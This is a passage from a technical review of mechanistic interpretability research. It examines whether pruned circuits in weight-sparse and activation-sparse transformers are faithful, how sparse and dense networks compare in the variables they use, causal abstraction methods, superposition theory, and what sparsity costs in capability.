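Removing parts of a network can give it an ability it did not have, for example by deleting one of two nodes that cancel each other. Suppose a female name activates one node that adds 4 to the score for "when" and another that subtracts 4. In the full network, the name has no effect on that score. If pruning deletes only the second node, the name makes the network strongly predict "when". A large network may contain many such pairs, so a search that is free to choose what to delete can produce behaviour that the whole network never shows. Drori cites earlier work in which masks alone made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks.

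Normalisation, which could restore weak activations in the SoLU models, can also amplify a small circuit's contribution, because a transformer normalises its activation vector just before its output. Suppose the vector has length 10 in the full model, and 30 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 3. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces this to 0.3. Now suppose a circuit keeps only three of these nodes, plus a few others that bring the vector's length to 0.4, and sets the rest to zero. The three nodes contribute only 0.3, but rescaling raises this to 0.75. The circuit therefore favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, with a tenth of the relevant nodes.

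Drori confirmed that pruning shortened the vector before the last normalisation. To remove the advantage, Drori divided the pruned model's activations by the same amounts as in the full model. In the example, the three nodes would then contribute only 0.03. As expected, the circuits became much larger at the same task loss. In one model they also handled same-gender sentences better, but in a smaller model they did worse, so normalisation does not explain all of the failures. Drori had tuned the search settings separately for each case, so some of this difference might be due to luck in the settings.

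The size of these effects depends on what replaces a deleted node. The OpenAI team used mean ablation, while Drori switched to zero ablation early on because it gave smaller circuits in all but one comparison. A commenter on the post was surprised by this, having usually found smaller circuits with mean ablation. Mean ablation keeps the average contribution of the deleted nodes, so it should usually shorten the vector less. Drori later acknowledged that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Neither zero nor the mean is a natural standard, so a circuit's size reflects the choice of ablation as well as the network. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replace each deleted part with whatever constant gives the lowest loss, and get smaller and more accurate circuits than with earlier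 methods.

The replication doesn't show that the original circuits are wrong, because it used zero ablation, much smaller models and English instead of Python, and its sparse models were trained alongside bridges, which translate between their activations and those of a dense model. Drori says the results reveal a flaw in pruning and have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea, which seems fair. The predicted bracket failures occurred in the full model, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed weights one at a time without searching for a circuit, so neither result depends on the pruned circuits being faithful. The 16-fold difference in circuit size does depend on pruning, in both the sparse and the dense model.

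### Stricter tests

The usual method misses cancellation because it deletes every node outside the circuit at once. If those nodes really do not matter, deleting any subset of them should do no harm. In the example with "when", restoring the second node would make the nonsense prediction disappear. A commenter on Drori's post proposed deleting random subsets, or letting an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. The adversary needs limits, such as using one subset for a whole batch of prompts, or it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit.

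In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) show how much a circuit's size can depend on the pruning method. They split the weight matrices of a small dense language model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights, then looked for the pieces behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. For this prediction, ordinary pruning found a circuit of six pieces, while pruning against random and adversarial deletions left 150.

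The six pieces correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two main pathways in the larger circuit, one carrying the princess's gender and the other detecting the verb. The small circuit was misleading mainly because it implied that nothing else mattered. Braun and colleagues also found that circuits from ordinary pruning often reached nearly 100% accuracy, well above the model's own. Such a gap is a warning sign, because the circuit must leave out something that lowers the model's accuracy. Even the larger circuit was incomplete, since the worst deletions the adversary found still lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443. These results come from a dense model, so they do not show how large the circuits in a weight-sparse model would become.

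Causal scrubbing is stricter in another way, because it also tests what each node is supposed to represent. The procedure, described in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, starts from an exact hypothesis about which parts of a network matter and what information they carry. If a part does not matter, we should be able to replace its activation with the one it had on a random other input. If a part represents only a certain quantity, we should be able to use its activation from any other input where that quantity is the same. The procedure works backwards from the output, making all the replacements the hypothesis allows, and measures how well the network still performs.

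For the string-closing circuit, one would run the network on a double-quoted string but take the quote-type channel's activation from another double-quoted string. Every node outside the circuit would take its activation from unrelated code. The network should still output a double quote.

Redwood Research prefers these replacements to zeros and averages because they remove only the link between a part's activation and the current input, while keeping the activation within its normal range and preserving its usual variation. This would help expose the wrong rule for "him" and "her". Setting the first name's nodes to zero leaves the second name as the only clue, so even a weak route from the second name can determine the answer. With activations from random prompts, the first name's nodes would indicate the wrong gender about half the time. A model that relied on the first name would then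 often predict the wrong pronoun, and the false hypothesis would fail the test.

Causal scrubbing has limits too. A hypothesis that every part of the network matters in every detail allows no replacements and passes automatically, so the test is useful only when combined with a preference for simple hypotheses. Redwood Research also says the test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis, and Drori thinks it may be too strict.

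Gao and colleagues had said in their original paper that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. Swapping activations that supposedly have the same meaning works for some tasks but not all. In early experiments, replacing the nodes outside a circuit with random activations was also a much harder test to pass than mean ablation. They defend mean ablation by arguing that pushing a network into unusual states should usually harm its performance, which would make circuits look worse than they are. That is reasonable for random deletions, but pruning chooses deletions that lower the task loss, so it can find the unusual states that improve performance.

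The necessity test gives some protection against unfaithful circuits, since a circuit that the full model never used should not be essential to it. But the test can't confirm a circuit's details. The pronoun circuit with even attention used the same head as the full model, so ablating that head's nodes could well damage the full model even though the circuit misrepresented where the head attends.

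Drori proposes choosing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Circuits in both sparse and dense models would probably grow. If hidden cancellation is more common in dense models, where each node has far more connections, their circuits might grow more, and the advantage of sparse training could be larger than 16-fold. If the sparse circuits grew more, part of the published advantage would have come from the pruning method.

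## Do sparse and ordinary networks use the same variables?

Few researchers have compared sparse networks directly with ordinary ones. The simplest comparison looks only at their mistakes.

### Shared mistakes

Gao and colleagues' sparse network counts brackets with a circuit that averages over all the tokens so far, so the network closes long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake on the same lists.

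This is good evidence for a shared variable because the failure was predicted from the sparse circuit. But a dense network could fail on long lists for another reason. For example, it might track depth correctly over short distances but lose an opening bracket that is too far back. Gao and colleagues traced the failure to a particular channel's activation in the sparse network but not in the dense one.

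Another prediction could distinguish these explanations. In the previous section's invented example, the threshold was 0.15, and a nested list of 25 tokens with two opening brackets had an average of 0.08. Putting a five-token comment with three unmatched opening brackets before that list would raise the average to 5/30, or about 0.17, so a network that averages should now close the list correctly. If the network had instead lost a distant bracket, the comment should not help.

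Gao and colleagues also compared sparse and dense networks' losses on individual tokens. Mostly the same tokens were hard for both, and their losses correlated about as strongly as those of dense networks trained from different random seeds. This is the right baseline, but the result is about the networks' predictions, not the variables they use to make them. Much of a token's difficulty comes from the text. After "for i" in Python, "in" is easy for any competent model, while the name of a new variable is hard for all of them. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy experiments, networks with the same loss had very different neurons.

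### Bridges between a sparse and a dense network

Comparing activations is harder, because channel 50 in one network need not match channel 50 in another. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse network together with bridges, which translate between its activations and those of an already trained dense network. Each attention block and each MLP has one bridge before it. The bridge's encoder, f, turns dense activations into sparse ones by applying a linear map and then keeping only the values furthest from zero. Its decoder, g, is a linear map in the opposite direction. A bridge is therefore an SAE for the dense network, but its latents must also be activations that the sparse network can compute with.

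The dense network stays fixed while training minimises four losses:

1. The sparse network's ordinary prediction loss.
2. The translation error, which is the normalised squared distance between f(dense activation) and the sparse activation, plus the distance between g(sparse activation) and the dense activation.
3. A loss for switching from dense to sparse. The dense network runs up to one bridge, f translates, and the sparse network finishes. The loss is the KL divergence between the result and the dense network's own prediction.
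4. The same loss for switching from sparse to dense, using g.

With L bridges there are 2^L ways to mix sparse and dense layers. Training covers only the runs that switch once.

The researchers then tested whether a variable in the sparse network could control the dense one. They hand-picked a channel from a pruned circuit and measured how its activation differed between two prompts. They used the decoder to translate this difference into a change in the dense network's activations, then applied that change at strengths from 0 to 1.

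In one test, the channel recorded whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. The researchers gave the dense network a double-quoted string and pushed its activations towards those for the single-quoted version. The probability of a single closing quote rose steeply.

The other test used a second sparse network bridged to the same dense one. The task was to follow "while True" with a colon and "return True" with a new line. The chosen channel was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. Changing it on "return True" made the dense network more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. This may be because the dense network also used other signals, or because the bridge translated this channel less well.

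Part of this agreement was built in by training. The fourth loss requires that translated sparse activations from a single-quoted string make the dense network produce a single quote, and likewise for double quotes. Swapping the whole translated activation should therefore change the quote in any well-trained pair. The steering test is stricter because it changes one channel and leaves the rest of the dense activation as it was. Training never rewarded such mixtures of two prompts. But if the two prompts differ mainly in that channel of the sparse network, changing it is nearly the same as swapping the whole activation.

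These two preliminary tests show that a sparse network can learn variables that connect to a dense network's behaviour, but not that it would find the same variables if trained by itself. To test that, researchers could train the two networks separately, freeze both, and only then fit the bridges.

### Copying a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues took the 8,192-neuron middle MLP of their Sparse Transformer and trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The dense MLP's squared error was about 8% of the output's variance.

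To see how each sparse neuron was represented in the dense network, they averaged the dense neurons' activations over the inputs on which the sparse neuron was active, then scaled these averages to add up to 1. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the opposite direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's total. The second number roughly follows from the first, since 8,192 sparse neurons each spread over 20 dense ones would make 163,840 links, or 160 per dense neuron.

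One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, which had to do with:

- body parts after "own"
- verbs after "they"
- "again" or "in" after "together"
- expressions of time after "upon"

The weights showed the same mixing. For each dense neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the sparse neurons' weight vectors, weighting each by its share in that dense neuron. The average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's actual weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairings. Sparse neurons that often occurred together also tended to share dense neurons more than those that rarely occurred together.

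This experiment shows how a dense layer can store sparse variables in polysemantic neurons, but not which variables a dense layer would learn in ordinary training. The dense layer was trained only to imitate the sparse one, so it had to store whatever variables the sparse layer used.

A better comparison would use the dense network from the same study that matched the Sparse Transformer's prediction loss. It also has 1,024 neurons per layer, and it was trained on the stories alone. Researchers could run both networks on the same text and repeat the measurement. If each sparse neuron again corresponded to a small group of dense neurons, the researchers could intervene on that group to test whether the dense network uses it the way the sparse network uses the neuron.

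### Training a network to use chosen variables

We can also examine agreement in networks where people have definitely imposed the variables. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) assign a group of a network's neurons to each variable in a small program. They then train the network to respond to interventions as the program does. They call this method interchange intervention training.

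Each step uses two inputs. The program runs on the first, but with a chosen variable set to the value it has on the second. The network also runs on the first, with the matching neurons set to their activations on the second. The loss measures the difference between the program's output and the network's. Interchange accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the network and program give the same answer.

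For example, one of their networks computes whether two inputs, x1 and x2, are both 1. Its hidden neurons are

n1 = 0.45x1 + 0.05x2

n2 = 0.05x1 + 0.50x2

and it answers "true" when n1 + n2 is greater than 1. This is correct for all four possible inputs. The program, however, has one variable for x1 and another for x2. If we take n1 from the input (1, 0) and n2 from (0, 1), their sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95. The network answers "false", while the program answers "true".

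Six of the 32 possible swaps failed in this way, giving an interchange accuracy of 81.25%. After a single training update strengthened the main weights and lowered the threshold, all 32 swaps succeeded. The network answered the four ordinary inputs the same way before and after the update, so its behaviour on those inputs could not have shown that the neurons now played the roles assigned to them.

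Geiger and colleagues then tried the method on larger networks. In one task, an image contains four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test images showed digits in positions where they had not appeared during training.

| Training | Correct answers on test images | Interchange accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
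| Interchange, swaps within one position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Ordinary, with recombined images added | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange, swaps between positions too | 93.9% | 94.9% |

Even the ordinary network had an interchange accuracy of 88.8% on the training images. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional design, which keeps information from different parts of the image separate. A network can therefore agree with a program partly because of its architecture. Swaps within one position raised accuracy on the training images to 99.5%, but this agreement did not generalize to the test images.

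They also trained BERT, a language model, to judge how two sentences are logically related. With the chosen variable assigned to a middle or later layer, interchange training brought both ordinary and interchange accuracy to nearly 100%. Adding more training examples instead gave perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy. Perfect answers therefore did not mean that the network used the assigned neurons, though it may have stored the variable elsewhere. Interchange training also did not reliably make networks use the assigned neurons. On the two hardest tests of a navigation task, the best method reached interchange accuracies of only about 12% and 8%.

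Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that this method never swaps neurons that have no assigned variable, so these neurons can do part of the computation unnoticed. The team added a loss that penalizes changes in the output when such neurons receive activations from another input. With this stricter method, they built 86 small transformers that carry out known circuits. The 16 main ones scored 100% on both requirements on validation data. In an example from the paper, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

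Even these circuits are imperfect, because setting the unassigned parts to zero affects the output, although replacing them with their averages does not. Each network also performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition.

These experiments show that a network can pass demanding intervention tests because someone trained it to pass them. A sparse network that passes such tests does use the variables, but it might not have used them without the sparsity penalty. The penalty is less specific than interchange training, since it doesn't specify which variables the network should use. Training with bridges is closer to interchange training, because it trains a sparse network to exchange activations with a particular dense one.

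### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interchange accuracy is based on the theory of causal abstraction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes a common version, which divides a network's variables into blocks and matches blocks to the variables of a simpler model. Intervening on a block must then have the same effect as intervening on the matching variable.

Since variables may be directions rather than groups of neurons, researchers often apply an invertible map to the activations, swap part of the result, and map it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs it. The theorem has some further conditions:

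- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer preserves all information about the input.
- Some activation in every layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the proof works because each input has its own activation. A swap combines parts of two mapped activations into a point that no ordinary input produces. The match comes from the map, which can work like a lookup table for swaps, sending each such point to an activation that gives whatever output the algorithm requires.

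Sutter and colleagues found such maps for Pythia language models, using sentences like "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Anna". Their algorithm has one variable for the order in which the names appear. With a complex map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which could not do the task. On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, a small network with random weights reached more than 80%.

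This matters for comparing sparse and dense networks because a sparse network can take the place of the algorithm. If the map is unrestricted, a dense network could match two sparse networks that give the same answers but use quite different variables.

### Limits that make a match informative

Requiring a linear map helps. In the name task, linear maps reached near-perfect interchange accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed the model's progress fairly closely. But the maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that even linear maps can learn part of a task.

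Linear maps can also join unrelated directions, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Suppose a coordinate g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one but has no effect on the verb. Another coordinate, n, makes the verb plural when it is positive. It is −1 for all our sentences, whose subjects are singular. Now define

p = g

q = n − 2g

This is an invertible linear map, and reversing it gives n = q + 2p. Suppose we take a sentence about a man and replace p with its value from a sentence about a woman, keeping q fixed. Then p rises by 2, so n rises by 4, from −1 to 3, and the verb becomes plural. The swap makes gender appear to control number, although the network never used gender to choose the verb's number.

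The researchers found such a map in a real language model, and another for a more plausible variable. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Using a slightly extended rotation, the researchers found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to represent this carried one, and swapping values along it changed the tens digit as expected. But removing the map's two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues note that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on the supposed variable to add.

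The steering tests with bridges show that a translated direction can change the dense network's output, but not that the network normally relies on it. To check this, researchers should measure whether dense activations along that direction already differ between single- and double-quoted strings, then remove the direction and see whether the network still closes strings correctly.

A map should also work on inputs that were not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their complex maps on names absent from the training sentences, interchange accuracy was low. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a good explanation should help predict what a system will do in new situations, though it accepts that, in a minimal sense, every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task. An explanation is more likely to help with such predictions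 if its variables are native to how the system works. Simple maps are useful partly because the variables they identify are less likely to come from the map itself.

Finally, a match needs to be compared with the same baselines as other scores, namely a random network and pairs of dense networks trained separately. If a sparse network matched a dense one as well as two dense networks match each other, both on new inputs and under ablation, that would be good evidence that sparse training keeps the usual variables.

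The failure on long lists doesn't depend on a choice of map, because nobody fitted one between the sparse bracket counter and the dense networks that made the same mistake. This makes it better evidence of a shared variable than the steering tests, even though it concerns only one task. A few prompts with unmatched brackets would be enough to test it further.

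## What sparsity costs in capability

Superposition makes a network harder to interpret, but it also lets a layer represent more features with the same number of neurons. If training discourages superposition, we should therefore expect the network to predict less well or to need to be larger to predict equally well.

### Computing with more features than neurons

The three colour arrows at the start only showed how a network stores features, but a network also has to combine them. Suppose a layer receives 1,000 features, each present (1) or absent (0), and has to detect every pair that occurs together, such as French and law. The obvious design gives each of the 499,500 pairs its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). This is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise.

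*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, counts how many are present, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. A later layer checks whether French and law are both present by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each has a 10% chance of reading any given feature. About 100 of them read both French and law. If only French and law are present, all 100 output 1, so their average is 1. If French and sport are present instead, only the ten or so of them that also read sport output 1, and the average is about 0.1. So 10,000 neurons can detect almost 500,000 pairs, as long as few features are present at once. If French occurs with four features other than law, the false reading for French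 and law rises to about 0.4.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a deep network with layers of width d can imitate a logic circuit with layers about d^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof covers very large networks with sparse, on-or-off features. The researchers acknowledge that real networks may also use continuous features or features that are often present.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for tasks like detecting pairs of features, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. They can store far more, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. The proof counts the different tasks a network might have to perform. With 1,000 features, each pair to be detected could be any of 499,500, so the weights need about 19 bits per pair to specify the task. A layer has about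 n² weights with a limited number of bits each, which limits how many pairs it can handle. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit, and point out that it restricts how far anyone can sparsify a network without losing some of its computation.

Giving up superposition increases the number of neurons more than the number of connections. In the example, one neuron per pair requires 499,500 neurons, but each reads only two features, for a total of about a million nonzero incoming weights. The 10,000 overlapping neurons read about 100 features each, which also makes about a million. But the larger layer's matrix has nearly 500 million entries, 50 times as many as the smaller layer's, so a computer that multiplies every entry, including the zeros, does 50 times as much work.

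### Superposition and scaling laws

The benefit of superposition depends on how rare the features are. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) studies a network that compresses many features into d dimensions and then recovers them. Without superposition, it can recover only d features. If the decoder cubes its inputs and each feature is present less than about once in d³ inputs, superposition can reduce the loss by about d² times as much as recovering d features would. For ten dimensions, that is a hundredfold difference, ignoring constant factors. The possible advantage shrinks as features become more common, and a purely linear decoder gains nothing from superposition.

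Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, connect superposition to scaling laws, the regular fall in loss as models grow. They trained small autoencoders on features of different frequencies and controlled superposition with weight decay, a term that shrinks weights during training. With strong weight decay, the networks represented the most frequent features and ignored the rest. When they reversed the term to push every feature's vector toward length one, the networks represented all the features with some overlap. At the same width, networks with more superposition had lower loss.

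The loss also fell faster with width when superposition was strong. With little superposition, the loss of a network of width m depends on how common the ignored features are. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss should fall roughly as 1/m^0.2, so doubling the width lowers it by only 13%. With strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between feature directions. The average squared overlap of many well-spread directions is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss.

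Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After they subtracted a constant for the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, the loss fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites two later papers whose experiments on language models support the same relation. This evidence fits the theory, but wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues did not test the effect of removing superposition from a language model.

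### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse weights cause the largest reported loss of capability. Gao and colleagues say that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. This gap comes from lost expressive power, inefficient training and poor use of hardware. Only the lost expressive power limits which variables a network of a given size can compute.

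Graphics processors get most of their speed from Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100 processor they perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights do not form solid blocks, so a program must either multiply the zeros too, using the Tensor Cores, or skip them and use the slower circuits. Gao and colleagues found that skipping them was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. If the running time below that point is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, skipping would be about ten times faster for a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand. Better software might therefore reduce the computing time for the sparsest models by roughly a factor of ten, if the published figure assumes that the zeros are multiplied too.

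Training would gain less from skipping zeros. For each weight matrix, a training step uses one multiplication to compute the outputs, a second to pass the error back to earlier layers, and a third to work out how each weight should change. The third multiplies two dense matrices, because even a weight that is now zero may become nonzero again. If all three take equally long, skipping zeros can make training at most three times faster. Gao and colleagues think an approximation could reduce the computation in the third multiplication. They also argue that even specialised chips could not make sparse multiplication as efficient as dense, since the wiring to connect any weight to any input takes up space.

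Inefficient training further reduces capability. Many neurons die, and Gao and colleagues doubt that their method searches efficiently for the best weights to keep. For the largest and sparsest models, gradually removing weights takes up to 80% of training.

To judge expressive power separately, we can hold the number of nonzero weights fixed and vary the number of places they could go. Gao and colleagues found that larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had lower loss and smaller circuits. One reason is that a weight's position also carries information. Recording which million weights are nonzero takes about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million places, and 11.4 million bits if there are a billion. So a nonzero weight in a very sparse network can contribute more than one in a dense network, which fits Adler and Shavit's result that the information in the weights limits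 computation.

### The frontier between loss and circuit size

Gao and colleagues plot each model's prediction loss against the average number of edges in its circuits for the 20 Python tasks. When they set more weights to zero while keeping the total number of weights fixed, the loss rose and the circuits shrank. The best combinations of loss and circuit size form a frontier. Widening the models improved the whole frontier, so a larger sparse model could match a smaller one's loss with smaller circuits.

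Longer training generally lowered the loss but made the circuits larger. Making activations sparser improved the frontier up to a point and then made it worse.

The frontier also depends on how we measure interpretability. Fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits, but the nodes were generally harder to replace with simple on-or-off switches. A network with fewer connections may need to encode more information in how strongly each node activates. The circuit sizes come from the pruning method that Drori criticised, so a stricter method could change the shape of the frontier.

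Gao and colleagues have had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in total, and their training method has to process all of them. They consider it infeasible to train interpretable models this way that are as capable as frontier models. Instead, they propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and looking for the patterns found there in more capable dense models.

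### Trading width for sparse activations

The cost of sparse activations looks much smaller. Korznikov and colleagues trained Sparse Transformers at every combination of seven widths and five limits on active neurons, including no limit. They fitted the results with

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Here M is the number of MLP neurons per layer divided by 256, the size of the vector that represents each token, and K is the number of neurons that can be active at once. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3% (a factor of 8^0.015). M has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3, to cancel this increase. Given the 95% confidence intervals for the two exponents, that factor could be between about 1.9 and 3.0.

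A 3% rise in loss matters in these models because doubling the width lowers loss by only 2.6%. The 2.3-fold figure compares a sparse network with an even sparser one. To match the loss of a dense network, a sparse network needed eight times the width, 8,192 neurons per layer instead of 1,024.

The sparse MLP also needs about four times as many multiplications as the dense MLP with the same loss, even if the program skips every inactive neuron after finding the eight strongest. To find those eight, it must calculate all 8,192 values, which takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token in each layer, compared with about 0.5 million for the entire dense MLP. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that mixtures of experts could avoid this extra computation, but these choose groups of neurons before calculating their values, which is a different constraint from choosing the eight strongest.

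There are several reasons not to extrapolate the formula to large language models:

- It has no constant term, so it predicts that the loss approaches zero as width grows. Real text is never perfectly predictable.
- For the main Sparse Transformer the formula gives a loss of 1.44, but the measured loss was 1.466. This error of nearly 2% is more than half the size of the predicted effect of reducing K from 64 to 8.
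- At the largest width, 22.9% of the neurons were dead when K was 8, compared with 3.5% at half that width. Adding still more neurons may therefore help less than the formula predicts.
- Every model used the same random seed, so the differences between them include an unknown amount of chance variation.

The training data are the most serious limitation. All 35 models have five layers and were trained on simple children's stories. Eight neurons per layer may be enough for a sentence about a lost toy, but a legal argument or a computer program could need many more features at once. Korznikov and colleagues say that models of this size cannot represent abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies.

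Sparse weights may reduce capability more than the Sparse Transformer does, partly because they also limit overlap between the directions that neurons write to. The Sparse Transformer still allows that overlap. But the two projects used different data and measures, so their losses in capability are hard to compare.

### Sparse attention at a fixed loss

Other researchers have made attention sparse, so that each token takes information from only a few others. *SPARTAN* (Lei and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for doing this in a transformer that predicts how objects in a scene will move. Suppose only one other object affects how an object moves. An ordinary transformer can predict the movement well as long as it gives that other object some attention, and nothing stops it from attending to irrelevant objects too. In *SPARTAN*, a connection between two objects is either open or closed,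 and training penalises open ones. Closing an irrelevant connection therefore reduces the penalty without harming the predictions, but closing the real one would make them worse.

According to Barez and colleagues, the method looks for the sparsest attention that keeps the loss at a dense network's level. Draye and colleagues (2026) adapted it to fine-tune a trained language model. Each attention head then attended only to specific tokens, and the model performed nearly as well as the original. With sparser attention, fewer components were involved when one feature influenced another, which made circuits easier to analyse.

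A nearly unchanged loss is less surprising when training requires it. The informative result is how many connections training can remove before the loss starts to rise. Barez and colleagues suggest that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. That is plausible, but fine-tuning could also have moved some computation from attention into the MLPs. Smithline and Mascioli observed computation moving the other way when they made MLPs sparse.

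The theory of superposition does not predict a large loss of capability from sparse attention. An attention head that attends to only one token can still copy a vector in which many features overlap. Sparse attention makes it clearer where information comes from without requiring the network to separate the features it moves.

### What a cost says about the variables

The cost of sparsity depends on what researchers hold equal in the comparison.

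| Held equal | What the comparison measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | Extra compute or width that the sparse network needs | 100 to 1,000 times the compute for sparse weights; 8 times the width for the Sparse Transformer |
| Width | How much the constraint worsens predictions | About 3% higher predicted loss when K falls from 64 to 8 |
| Nonzero weights | How much a choice of more places for the weights helps | Lower loss and smaller circuits in larger weight-sparse models |

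Comparing sparse and dense networks trained with equal compute would show how much capability someone with a fixed budget gives up by choosing sparsity. It would also favour dense networks for reasons unrelated to their variables, such as the speed of Tensor Cores. Networks with equal loss predict equally well, but the sparse one is usually wider. If it has a separate neuron for some concept and the dense network does not, the extra width may be the cause rather than the sparsity. It is therefore best to compare a sparse network with two dense networks, one of equal loss and one of equal width.

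If a sparse network has a much higher loss than a dense network of equal width, and better training does not reduce the difference, the constraint has probably removed some computation that the dense network relied on. The sparse network is then an incomplete guide to the dense one, however clear its circuits are. The two networks could still share the variables behind what the sparse one does well.

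A small drop in capability is harder to interpret because the sparsity penalty could have revealed the dense network's variables, replaced them or left them hidden. The normalisation that restored SoLU's performance may have allowed superposition to return. Joint training did not raise the loss, and Gemma's accuracy was similar with four dictionaries, but neither result shows that the variables stayed the same.

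A network can also lose rare variables entirely with little change in its average loss. Suppose a concept matters on one token in 100,000, and a network without it has a loss 5 units higher on that token. The average loss then rises by only 0.00005. For a Sparse Transformer with 8,192 neurons per layer, the fitted formula predicts a rise of about 0.044 when K falls from 64 to 8. Losing nearly 900 such concepts would raise the average by that much, but so would slightly worse predictions on every token. In Liu and colleagues' toy networks, the rare features were the ones that disappeared when the networks did not use superposition. Researchers should therefore report which tokens become harder to predict, especially those that depend on rare concepts.

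Widening the sparse network can help show why its predictions got worse. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons for features to share dimensions. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions to save room, since they rarely occur together. The days of the week might share a plane because their positions in it represent their order. If a sparsity constraint only separates unrelated features, extra width should restore the lost performance. If it also breaks up an arrangement that later layers use, the network might still do worse on questions about which day comes next, even when it is wide enough to match the dense network's average loss.
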